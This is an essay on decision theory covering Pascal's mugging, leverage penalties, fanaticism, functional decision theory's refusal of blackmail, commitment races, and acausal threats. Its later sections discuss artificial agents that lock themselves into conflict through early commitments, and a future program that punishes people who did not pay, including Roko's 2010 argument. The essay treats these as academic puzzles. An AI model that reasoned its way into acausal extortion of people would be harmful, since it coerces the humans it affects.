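The economist Robin Hanson offers one response to Pascal's mugging. If the fates of *X* people are at stake, only a few people can be in a position to decide them alone, so before you look at any evidence, the chance that you are one of those few should be no more than roughly 1 in *X*. Multiplying the *X* lives by this chance gives at most about one expected life, however large *X* is. Yudkowsky calls this a *leverage penalty* and discusses its drawbacks at length in *Pascal's Muggle*.

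Suppose the stranger tears a hole in the sky and shows you an image of himself at a keyboard. You should presumably start to take him seriously. But if you initially gave his claim a probability of one in a googolplex, nothing you could see in a lifetime would be strong enough evidence to make it likely. You would also have to reject a simple, well-confirmed equation in physics if it implied that humanity could have a googolplex descendants.

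The penalty causes much less trouble when the numbers are smaller. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, all depending on the people now on Earth. The prior chance of being in such a position is about 10⁻⁶⁸, but 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome that, and a person gets far more than that by looking around a room.

Even with the torn sky, the penalty might allow a sensible response. If the sight is a billion times more likely when the stranger is honest, the chance that he is honest rises from 1 in *X* to a billion in *X*, and paying saves a billion expected lives. You would then pay because of the evidence, whatever number he had named. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky)*, another forum post, agrees that anyone would pay at this point. Yudkowsky is bothered that you would hand over five dollars while remaining almost certain that the stranger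 was lying. He would prefer to conclude that his original probability had been a mistake.

The leverage penalty also has to be combined with the complexity penalty. On its own, it gives an offer to save *X* people an expected value of one life, and does the same for an offer to save *X*/500 people. You could therefore pay the stranger a penny instead of five dollars and still expect to save a life. Worse, if every size of promise contributes about one expected life, the sum over all sizes is infinite. Yudkowsky combines the two penalties so that the sum converges, though he still regards the problem as open. And since Hanson's reasoning concerns the number of people you affect, it doesn't clearly apply to Bostrom's Pascal, who would receive all of the happy days himself. Yudkowsky suggests counting causal events instead of people, which might cover that case.

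### The devil's tickets

Baumann and Hanson discuss what you should believe about a mugger. But even if you know that the odds are tiny, you still have to decide whether a large enough prize justifies any sacrifice. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every answer has a serious drawback.

In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. That seems a very good trade. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and lower the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

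Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if it favours giving up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. They call it *timid* if there is some prize for which no increase in size could make up for even a slight fall in probability. The proof that we must accept a reckless theory, a timid theory, or something worse goes as follows.

1. Start with any prize that you are certain to get.
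2. Suppose that timidity is false. Then there is always some larger prize that makes up for a slight fall in probability, so we can find a second prospect that is slightly less likely to pay out but better than the first.
3. Repeat this with the second prospect, then the third. A finite number of slight falls will take the probability from 1 to any level above zero.
4. If each prospect is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. This step assumes *transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
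5. So a sufficiently large prize with a tiny probability is better than the certain prize, which is recklessness.

Every theory is therefore timid, reckless, or non-transitive. Expected utility theory with no limit on utility is reckless, which lets the mugger exploit it. The proof also works for bad outcomes, with years of suffering in place of years of life. Yudkowsky's stranger relies on people being negatively reckless, meaning that they would accept many years of suffering for certain to avoid a tiny chance of sufficiently many more.

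Schwitzgebel, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), responds that we can do without formal decision theory when it leads to paradoxes about huge values, as people have done for most of history. That may be good advice for someone facing a mugger, but it is less useful to someone holding one of the devil's tickets, who still has to decide when to stop trading.

### Limiting value, or ignoring small chances

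The most natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on utility. If no number of happy days could be worth more than a million times Pascal's wallet, the mugger's best promise would be worth at most a ten-billionth of the wallet. Stopping threats also requires a lower limit, which is harder to accept. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that additional years of bad life become less bad as they accumulate, and it would be strange to think that a murder matters less because the murderer has already killed many people.

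An upper limit also has odd effects when the odds are perfectly ordinary. Suppose that 10¹⁰ years of happy life would bring you very close to the limit, and that a fair coin decides what you get:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Second gamble | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

Since the extra years on heads add almost nothing, the extra second of misery can make the second gamble worse. Few people would agree.

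A limit on utility doesn't stop people from chasing remote possibilities either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia with a well-documented and happy past. Its historians can't quite rule out the theory that an earlier generation forged the records to hide centuries of horror. If the records are true, the world is already close to the limit, so helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. If they are forged, the world is well below the limit, and helping a few people would add more. The inhabitants might therefore do better to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the records are forged.

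Another approach is to ignore chances below some threshold, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 would let you refuse both muggers. But any outcome becomes improbable if you describe it in enough detail. You may have an even chance of ten happy years, but those years could go in countless ways, each with a negligible chance. If you ignored all of those ways, you would be ignoring the ten happy years too.

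Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better rule, *tail discounting*, under which an agent ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at each end whose combined probability falls below the threshold, except to break ties. This avoids the description problem but makes the threshold extremely important. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it is no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it. The rule still favours giving up any certain good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize, which hardly seems less reckless than doing so for a 1 in 100,000 chance.

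Nicholas Smith argues for a threshold on the grounds that people can't calculate with perfect precision, so any sensible rule must allow a margin of error. If you may ignore outcomes with zero probability, you may also ignore those with a probability below some small number ε. Wilkinson (2020) replies in *In defense of fanaticism* that this new rule would need its own margin of error, so you could ignore probabilities below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all of them.

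The other argument is Bradley Monton's. He doubts that the long-run case for maximising expected value applies to a human life, because you live only once, and too briefly to have any real chance of winning a bet like Pascal's. Wilkinson grants that this is a fair point about your own life. But moral choices affect the whole world, where countless people are gambling, and over enough gambles even the fanatical choices will turn out well overall. Monton's argument is therefore stronger against Bostrom's mugger, who offers Pascal something for himself, than against Yudkowsky's stranger. Still, Wilkinson's reply works best when the gambles are independent, whereas if magic powers don't exist, paying a billion muggers will achieve no more than paying one.

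### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson defines *fanaticism* as the view that, for any modest certain gain and any tiny probability, there is some gain so large that even that probability of it is better than the certain gain. This is close to what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. In his example, you can either give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria or fund speculative research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson defends choosing the research.

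Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson thinks intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one experiment he cites, some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. He also offers arguments that do not assume expected value theory. One is a version of the devil's tickets. Another begins with the idea that the better of two gambles should remain better if all the values in both are multiplied by the same amount.

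Suppose fanaticism is false, so that for some probability ε and some certain gain *v*, no prize with probability ε is better than *v*. If a large enough prize with probability ε is still better than some smaller certain gain, then scaling up both the prize and the gain until the gain equals *v* changes their ranking, although the two gambles have the same structure as before. If no prize with probability ε is better than even the smallest certain gain, then somewhere between ε and 1 there are two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than a trivial prize at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results harder to accept than fanaticism.

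His last arguments concern the distant past. Someone who cares about the total value of the world's history is uncertain about that total, partly because nobody knows how well life went in ancient civilisations. Suppose they can either save one life for certain or take a tiny chance of saving a vast number. Saving one life brings the world up to a given total only if it would otherwise have fallen short by one life or less, while the gamble has a tiny chance of making up a far larger shortfall. If their uncertainty about the past is spread widely enough, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching every total. It is then better by *stochastic dominance*, a principle that even most opponents of fanaticism accept.

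So an opponent of fanaticism may have to prefer the gamble because she is unsure what happened in ancient Egypt or the Indus Valley, even though her choice can't affect either. Worse, if she spent years studying the Indus Valley and learned exactly how good life was there, she would no longer prefer the gamble, whatever she found. She knows this in advance, yet she must prefer the gamble until she has done the research.

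But fanatics can end up in a similar position. In the *St Petersburg gamble*, you have a ½ chance of winning 2 units of utility, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. Suppose you hold one such ticket and I offer you another just like it. Once you learned what your ticket had won, you would want to swap it for mine, whatever the amount. You know this in advance, yet the two tickets are equally good. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory faces a similar problem, whether or not it uses expected utility, unless it gives up an even more basic principle of dominance. Recklessness also leads back to Pascal's Wager, because if a tiny chance of some enormous finite reward is better than a certain good, the same chance of an infinite reward must be better too.

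The debate is not settled. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines the arguments about distant times and places, and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023) defends one of them against Russell's objections. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) uses the same kind of background uncertainty to reach a more moderate position, which requires people only to avoid stochastically dominated options. Given enough uncertainty about the rest of the world, this requirement supports many of the gambles that expected value favours, but not those that depend on sufficiently small chances of extreme outcomes. This seems to me the most attractive compromise, though it leaves open whether one in 10 quadrillion is small enough.

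### Do opposite possibilities cancel?

Even a fanatic can refuse the mugger if refusing is just as likely as paying to bring an enormous reward. This resembles the many gods objection to Pascal's Wager. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observes that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause endless suffering in some world outside ours, but that not typing it might do so too, so nobody worries.

Hiller and Hasan develop this reply in a story. As Pascal is about to pay, a stranger asks how he knows that another visitor won't reward him with 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing. Pascal has considered the remote possibility that the mugger raised but overlooked all those that favor refusing. Hiller and Hasan would set a remote possibility aside only when an equally good and equally likely one balances it. Otherwise, they think small chances count. Stepping away from a mugger lowers your chance of being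 hit, for example, so you should take that into account.

The balance must be more exact when the stakes are larger. In Bostrom's case, the chance of a reward for paying is worth 100 days. If the chance of the same reward for refusing is 99% as great, it is worth 99 days, and the one-day difference only just makes up for losing the wallet. Pascal can therefore keep his wallet if the two chances are within 1% of each other. But with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, the chances would have to match to more decimal places than anyone could write down. Yudkowsky sees no reason why they should match so closely, and any remaining difference would determine what to do.

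The mugger's words might make such a difference. Another commenter argues that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so the mugger is at least slightly more likely to kill people if you refuse than if you pay. Others answer that he may not be human, and that someone who opens with an outrageous story to get money has given little reason to trust him. A commenter on a later post, *Loss aversion?*, adds that the mugger's claim also makes other strange hypotheses more likely, such as that he is an evil tempter.

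Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger's words are evidence against him, because someone with unlimited powers would hardly need a wallet. This is a good reason to think he is less likely to have the powers, but it doesn't show that the possible outcomes of paying and refusing cancel out. If he does have them, he might still be more likely to reward people who pay than people who refuse, and with large enough stakes that difference would be enough to favour paying. The symmetry reply therefore works well against Bostrom's figures but much less well against Yudkowsky's, unless a leverage penalty or something like it has already reduced the stakes.

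### A mugging without a mugger

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* gives the argument more realistic stakes. A man in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer is also developing a vaccine, but needs another £2 to keep the electricity on. The brewery will get that £2 if Pascal buys the man a pint.

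Pascal puts the probability of the plague at one in a billion and, if the plague is real, the probability that the story about the brewery is true at one in a million. The probability that both are true is therefore one in a quadrillion. Humanity might have ten quadrillion future members, so buying the pint would save ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early. But even if he puts the chance of that at 99% and counts no lives saved in those cases, buying the pint still saves a tenth of a life in expectation, so he buys it.

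The man then warns Pascal that he will face the same problem every day for the rest of his life, because even his ordinary choices could affect the future of humanity. For example, driving to one shop would take him past an important diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that going to the other shop could also lead to disaster, because its bright orange packaging might put some future leader in a reckless mood. But as with the muggers, the two possibilities aren't equally likely just because Pascal can imagine both. He will have to keep working out which of his acts is least likely to end the human race.

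Nobody threatens Pascal on the road. Even in the pub, the man says only that other people will release a plague, which Schelling would call a warning, not a threat. A limit on utility, a threshold for small chances or a leverage penalty would apply in the same way to the envoy, the plague, the promise of happy days and the threat to kill simulated people, as long as it covered bad outcomes as well as good ones.

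One of Yudkowsky's commenters gives a different reason for refusing to pay. He says that if he gave in to threats like the stranger's, anyone could control him by naming a big enough number, and other people would hear about it. This reason applies to the stranger's threat but not to Pascal's choice of which road to take to the shops.

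## Refusing threats as a policy

The commenter who wouldn't let strangers control him with big numbers was thinking partly of what other people would hear. But there is also an argument, based on how the threatener chose you, for refusing even when nobody will hear about it, no further threats will come, and you are certain that he means what he says.

### How well the extortionist must predict

In the earlier example, a man will do 1,000 worth of damage to your house unless you pay him 100. Suppose he studies each householder before he knocks, and is right with probability *a* about whether they would pay. He threatens only the people he expects will pay, and he always carries out the threat if they refuse.

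A householder who would pay gets a visit with probability *a*, so she loses 100*a* on average. A householder who would refuse gets a visit only if he misjudges her, which happens with probability 1 − *a*, and she then loses 1,000. Refusing is therefore the better policy when

1,000(1 − *a*) < 100*a*,

which means when *a* is more than 10/11, or about 91%.

| Accuracy | Average loss if you would pay | Average loss if you would refuse | Better policy |
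|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 10 | Refuse |
| 10/11 | 90.9 | 90.9 | Equally good |
| 0.8 | 80 | 200 | Pay |

If he demands *d* and threatens a harm of *h*, refusing is better when *a* exceeds *h*/(*h* + *d*). Demanding 900 instead of 100 lowers this threshold to about 53%, so refusing is easier to justify when the demand is larger. Threatening a harm of 10,000 for the same 100 raises the threshold to about 99%. The argument is therefore weakest against someone who threatens a vast harm and demands very little, as Yudkowsky's stranger does. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, a refuser who gives tiny chances their full weight would need the stranger to be almost infallible about whom to approach.

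So far we have compared policies. Once the extortionist is at your door, paying costs 100, refusing costs 1,000, and his accuracy *a* no longer affects the comparison, so causal and evidential decision theorists both pay. If he is 99% accurate, payers like them lose 99 on average. The day before, either would have preferred to be a refuser, and the visit doesn't show that this preference was mistaken, because the calculation behind it already allowed for a visit.

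### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case in which the threatener can't back down. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the target. She has written a program that would publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the target can stop it, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are perfect. When the program starts, it sends the target a letter.

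Bob could keep his money if he thought that Alice would never press her button. The target of mechanical blackmail can't hope that the blackmailer will back down, because if the target refuses, the harm will follow without any further decision by her. Causal and evidential decision theorists pay because they would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she blackmails them.

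Fiona, the functional decision theorist in the paper, reasons differently. The blackmailer has predicted what Fiona's decision procedure would do on receiving a letter, so Fiona considers each possible output of that procedure:

1. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees it and starts the program. Fiona gets the letter and loses $1,000.
2. If the output is "refuse", the blackmailer foresees that instead and never starts the program. Fiona loses nothing.

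Fiona therefore refuses. Her reasoning seems strange because she is holding the letter while she imagines a world in which it never came. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that she is ignoring evidence. She uses the letter to identify her decision, which is what to do on receiving one, but not to rule out worlds where that decision would have kept it from arriving. Her choice and the blackmailer's prediction both depend on what a single decision function outputs, even though her choice doesn't cause the prediction. Levinstein and Soares (2020) call this kind of link *subjunctive dependence* in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the version of the theory published in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

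If the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, Fiona never gets a letter, so she loses nothing by being willing to refuse. It would be contradictory for a perfect predictor to blackmail someone who would refuse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published an exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent that takes its title from this idea, *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017).

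Refusing can cost money if the blackmailer makes mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the blackmailer has a 0.0009 probability of mistaking a refuser for a payer. Refusers then get a letter 0.09% of the time and lose $900 on average, whereas payers always get one and lose $1,000. Fiona still refuses, even after getting a letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

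Fiona would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%. At 0.11%, for example, refusing would cost her $1,100 on average. (The paper prints this figure as 0.011%, which must be a mistake, since refusing would then cost only $110.) Functional decision theory therefore does not require refusing every threat. Fiona would also hand over her 100 if the extortionist at the door were only 80% accurate.

### Blackmail by someone who does no harm

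Another puzzle called "blackmail" works differently. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine an artificial agent that plays the stock market. It has heard rumours about the head of a company it has invested in and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for her honesty finds out whether the scandal is real. She can also read the agent's source code and predict perfectly what it will do.

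She sends the agent a message asking for $100 million, but only in two situations. Either there is no scandal and she predicts that the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it will not. In the message she explains this rule without revealing which situation has arisen.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory pays because, given that the message has come, paying would mean there is no scandal and a loss of only $100 million, while refusing would mean there is a scandal and a loss of $150 million. But paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal, and Soares and Fallenstein call it a needless loss. An agent disposed to pay gets the message and pays $100 million whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, and loses $150 million to the scandal in the remaining 0.4%. Its average loss is $99.6 million + $0.6 million = $100.2 million. An agent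 disposed to refuse loses only the $0.6 million on average.

Defenders of evidential decision theory often reply to such cases that an agent who knows its own motives well enough will stop treating its choice as evidence about anything else. That doesn't help here, because the researcher's rule for sending the message makes payment evidence of good news however well the agent knows itself.

Soares and Fallenstein contrast this with *counterfactual blackmail*, which has the same structure as mechanical blackmail. A researcher releases a computer virus that will crash the market, costing her and the agent at least $150 million each, unless the agent wires her $100 million within a day. She releases it only if she is confident that the agent will pay.

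| | Evidential blackmail | Counterfactual and mechanical blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sender create the danger? | No | Yes |
| Causal decision theorist | Refuses | Pays |
| Evidential decision theorist | Pays | Pays |
| Functional decision theorist | Refuses | Refuses |

Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse the researcher who knows about the scandal, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a similar case about a letter and a rumour of termites. Suppose the termites are real, and each theorist is asked what would have happened if her decision had been to pay. The causal decision theorist answers that she would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have lost the money too. Fiona, the functional decision theorist, answers that she would have had the termites but no letter.

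Evidential blackmail is a serious problem for evidential decision theory, but it gives little reason to adopt a policy of refusing threats. The researcher doesn't propose to make the agent worse off, and nothing she does affects whether the scandal happens. She is in effect asking the agent to pay for evidence that there will be no scandal. An agent who considers only what the payment would cause can therefore refuse without taking a view on extortion.

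### Choosing the worse outcome knowingly

The main objection to Fiona's policy concerns the unlucky refuser who gets a letter anyway. The philosopher Schwarz raises it in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which is based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He imagines that you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and that you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not infallibly, and you are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. You are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail altogether is not one of your options, even if people who refuse seldom face it.

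Fiona might well pay the dollar too. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer mistakenly blackmails fewer than about one in a million people who would refuse. The theories therefore differ in Schwarz's example only when the blackmailer is that accurate. His point still holds in those cases, because Fiona accepts ruin rather than pay a dollar, for the sake of a benefit that she knows has gone to other possible versions of herself.

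One reply, which a commenter on Schwarz's post quotes from a forum user, is that the person considering the demand may exist only as a hypothetical in the blackmailer's reasoning. If so, deciding to refuse prevents the blackmail. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. His confidence would be harder to justify if the blackmailer predicted his response by running a detailed simulation of him, in which case even a causal decision theorist might have some reason to refuse. But an ordinary blackmailer who has formed an impression of her target hasn't created a second person who could wonder whether to pay.

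Another reply is that refusers do better overall. Schwarz says this depends on how you measure success. Among people who have received the demand, those who pay do far better. Over whole lives, refusers may do better because they receive fewer demands, and he grants that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might gain by following functional decision theory. He doesn't accept that this makes refusing rational, and would prefer to judge a theory by its results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. Yudkowsky and Soares would credit functional decision theory for the threats its followers never receive. The payoffs alone can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree only about which payoffs to count.

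Even over whole lives, which policy does better depends on who else is around. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expected you to take that box alone and leave another $1,000 that you could also have. Functional decision theorists leave the $1,000. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, imagines a demon who fills the box only for people who would take both the box and the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, so functional decision theorists find it empty. Someone could likewise reward people for being willing to pay blackmailers.

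Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that their theory does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in the problem at hand. Schwarz's demon responds to what people would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no important difference, since both predictors favour people with a certain disposition. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) defends the idea of fair problems by arguing that nobody would require any other way of making decisions to succeed in unfair ones too. A commenter on Schwarz's post points out, perhaps more usefully, that people constantly judge whether others are trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. The relevant empirical question for extortion is whether more people leave refusers alone than go out of their way to punish them.

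### The bomb and the poor predictor

In *A critique of functional decision theory*, MacAskill (2019) turns the complaint about unlucky refusers into a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*: if you know exactly what each option will bring, you should choose the one that is best for you. He then describes a case in which functional decision theorists violate it.

You must take one of two boxes. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. The left box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because a simulation of you took the right box. If the simulation had taken the left box, the predictor would have put no bomb in it. She made a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note telling you what she predicted and where the bomb is. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn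 from what you do.

The case has the structure of extortion, since the danger exists only because the predictor expected you to pay $100 to avoid it. Causal and evidential decision theorists pay, while a functional decision theorist takes the box with the bomb. A policy of taking the right box costs $100 each time, and a policy of taking the left box kills you once in 10²⁴ cases. Taking the left box is better on average unless dying is more than 10²⁶ times as bad as losing a dollar.

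Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, defends this choice in a reply to MacAskill. He argues that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a policy by its expected value over everything that could have happened from the start. MacAskill objects that it would be absurd to ignore what you have since learned. If you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches but have found that you prefer hummus, you should order hummus. Demski agrees, because the best policy from the start is to order whatever you turn out to like. He accepts that a policy can respond to new information, but denies that the information should change how you rank the policies.

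This makes the theory clearer, but it won't persuade someone who is looking at the bomb. She can accept Demski's arithmetic and still ask why an average over cases she knows are not hers should matter to her now.

MacAskill also argues that functional decision theory applies to far fewer cases than its defenders suppose, because someone can predict your choice without modelling your reasoning. For example, the predictor in Newcomb's problem might base her prediction on your nationality, because Scots tend to leave the $1,000 and the English tend to take it. Her prediction would be correlated with your choice but wouldn't depend on how you reason, so a functional decision theorist would treat it like the lesion that causes both smoking and cancer.

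The same goes for an extortionist who picks people for their accents or their expensive cars. He may be right 95% of the time about who will pay, but he would still have come if you were going to refuse. The accuracy used in the calculation at the door must therefore measure how much less often he would approach you if your way of reasoning led to refusal. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because most predictions are of the cruder kind. For extortion, it looks more like a sensible limit, since refusing on principle has little point if the extortionist doesn't respond to principles. But it narrows the argument's scope, because few human extortionists are likely to be 91% accurate by following their targets' reasoning.

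It is also hard to say where crude prediction ends and modelling begins. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, compares two predictors who always make the same predictions, one by checking for a gene and the other by running a simulation. A functional decision theorist responds to them differently, although it seems the method shouldn't matter if the predictions always agree. Fiona could reply that the predictions would not agree if her reasoning had come out differently, because the simulation's result would change and the gene would not.

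That reply depends on what would be true if a fixed mathematical function had a different output, and Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as an unsolved problem. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition of this kind. MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems are running the same procedure. If a foreign calculator shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and none when ours does, whether it is doing the same sums depends on what people there mean by the sign. These objections matter little when a predictor has an exact copy of you, but they make the theory much harder to apply to a person who has only watched you for a week.

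### Refusing for causal reasons

A causal decision theorist can also refuse threats if refusing has effects she cares about. The simplest such effect is on her reputation. At the door, refusing costs 900 more than paying, so it is worth the broken windows if it would prevent more than nine later demands for 100. Concern for reputation explains much ordinary stubbornness. But it gives no reason to refuse a threat that is secret or certain to be the last, which is why Schwarz included those conditions in his example.

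She can also commit herself in advance. Schwarz calls this *binding* and is sympathetic to the view that an ideally rational agent could do it. In his account, someone who has bound herself to refuse makes no decision when the letter arrives and carries out her plan like an automaton. MacAskill similarly suggests using causal decision theory to evaluate characters as well as acts. Paying the blackmailer may then be the right act even though, if other people can tell what sort of person you are, the right sort of person to be is one who refuses. He would call the refusal an irrational act that comes from a rational disposition.

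A blackmailer would see no difference between Fiona and a causal decision theorist who has successfully bound herself to refuse. But a causal decision theorist who first thought about blackmail this morning sees nothing to gain from binding herself against a blackmailer who studied her last year. Fiona refuses even if she has never considered the matter before, because the blackmailer could have worked out what she would conclude.

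Schwarz prefers to change what the target wants. In his example, Stormy knows about Donald's indiscretion, and Donald can either pay her or ruin them both by exposing her as a blackmailer. If he is proud enough to prefer ruining them both to giving in, refusing is his best option, and Stormy has no reason to threaten him. Likewise, a householder who values defiance at more than 900 would turn the extortionist away without needing an unusual decision theory. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have favoured people with such preferences.

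Pride is easy to see, so it can deter people who couldn't follow a target's reasoning. But it is less discriminating than Fiona's policy. When the extortionist is only 80% accurate, Fiona pays, while the proud householder refuses and gets her windows broken one time in five. Whether this leaves her worse off depends on how much satisfaction she gets from refusing.

### Threateners who commit first

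These ways of refusing all work by giving the threatener a reason not to make the threat. They fail if he has already decided to threaten everyone, regardless of how he expects them to respond. Suppose that a fraction *k* of extortionists threaten everyone, while the rest predict with 99% accuracy who would pay and threaten only those people. People who would pay lose 99 + *k* on average, and people who would refuse lose 10 + 990*k*. Refusing is the better policy only if *k* is below about 9%.

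An extortionist who threatens people regardless of their policies takes a risk, because carrying out a threat usually leaves him worse off. With Alice's figures, threatening everyone is profitable only if fewer than two-thirds of people refuse. If refusal is common, such extortionists should be rare, which makes refusal a better policy for everyone. But when most people pay, these extortionists will flourish, and a lone refuser will suffer the threatened harm without deterring anyone.

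Schelling advised targets to commit themselves before the threatener does. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers what happens when both sides follow this advice. He is concerned with *consequentialists*, by which he means agents who look only at the expected consequences of their options and don't care whether someone created those options by behaving badly. He describes them as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. If two of them play chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

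An agent commits first in a commitment race if the other agent learns of its commitment while still having a choice to make, regardless of which commitment was made earlier. An agent that expects others to study its reasoning therefore has an incentive to commit before thinking for long, and in particular before thinking about them. Kokotajlo regards adopting an updateless decision theory as a way of making many commitments at once, so a target who adopts a principled policy of refusing threats has also joined the race.

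If an extortionist commits himself to ignoring Fiona's policy, she can argue that he did so because he expected to gain from it, so she should refuse him too, and then he would have had no reason to commit himself. But he can reason in the same way about her refusal. If she refuses because she expects this to deter extortionists, he can gain by being someone it doesn't deter. The principle that one should choose the best policy doesn't determine which of them has to adapt to the other.

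If neither adapts, both may suffer badly. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that each resolve, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same proportion of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as extortion, and their commitments lock them into a war that neither wanted.

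Kokotajlo doesn't claim that this is the most likely outcome, and people seem to avoid it most of the time. He suggests that this is partly because they are bad at making binding commitments. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and fortunately she couldn't commit herself to it. Software that can rewrite its own code might not have this protection.

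The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligent agent could resist such pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The revised claim is that both sides may still race to commit, but that the proposed method could stop a small conflict from becoming a disaster if their demands overlap only a little.

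## Threats from agents who cannot contact us

An *acausal threat* is one that nobody sends. It works only through each side's reasoning about the other, so the threatener could live in the distant future or too far away for any signal to reach us. The best-known example comes from an argument that a forum user called Roko published in 2010, about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who did not help create it. Other users of the forum broadly rejected the argument, and their reasons show how much an acausal threat requires.

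### Alice and Bob

Suppose Alice lives now and Bob is a computer program that will first run many years from now. (Alice, the extortionist in the button example, is the target here.) Alice can leave 100 in an account for Bob. If he finds the account empty, he can do her 1,000 worth of harm, losing 20 himself. They never communicate, but Alice has a copy of Bob's program and can work out from it what he will do.

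If the program punishes people who leave nothing, Alice knows that keeping her money will cost her 1,000. She then has as much reason to pay as a householder who is sure that the man at the door will carry out his threat.

Suppose first that Bob is a causal decision theorist. By the time he runs, the account is either full or empty. If it is empty, punishing Alice would cost him 20 and put nothing in it, so he doesn't punish her. Alice can see this in his program, so she keeps her 100. Bob couldn't tempt her with a reward either, because she can see that he would gain nothing by rewarding her once he had the money.

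Now suppose that Bob follows functional decision theory. Alice predicts him by working through the same steps he will later use, so she must reach the same answer. The forum essay *Notes on "Can you control the past"* uses a calculator example to show why this needs no influence running backwards in time. You check on a calculator whether 7 divides 1,331, and place a bet on the result. Later, someone else tests whether 1,331 is prime, which includes checking whether 7 divides it. The shared step had to give the same result both times, even though the later test didn't cause your bet.

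Bob treats his decision as a shared step of this kind. If he decides to punish non-payment, Alice foresees it and pays, and he gains 100 without having to punish anyone. If he decides not to, she foresees that and pays nothing. He therefore decides to punish non-payment.

Bob makes his threat with the same reasoning that Fiona used to resist mechanical blackmail. She is willing to suffer the harm so that the demand never comes, just as Bob is willing to pay for a punishment so that Alice never refuses. An evidential decision theorist would be a less reliable threatener. Before he looked in the account, he would be glad to learn that he was the sort of person who punishes, because that would suggest that Alice had paid. Once he found the account empty, he would know that she hadn't, and punishing her would no longer be evidence of anything good.

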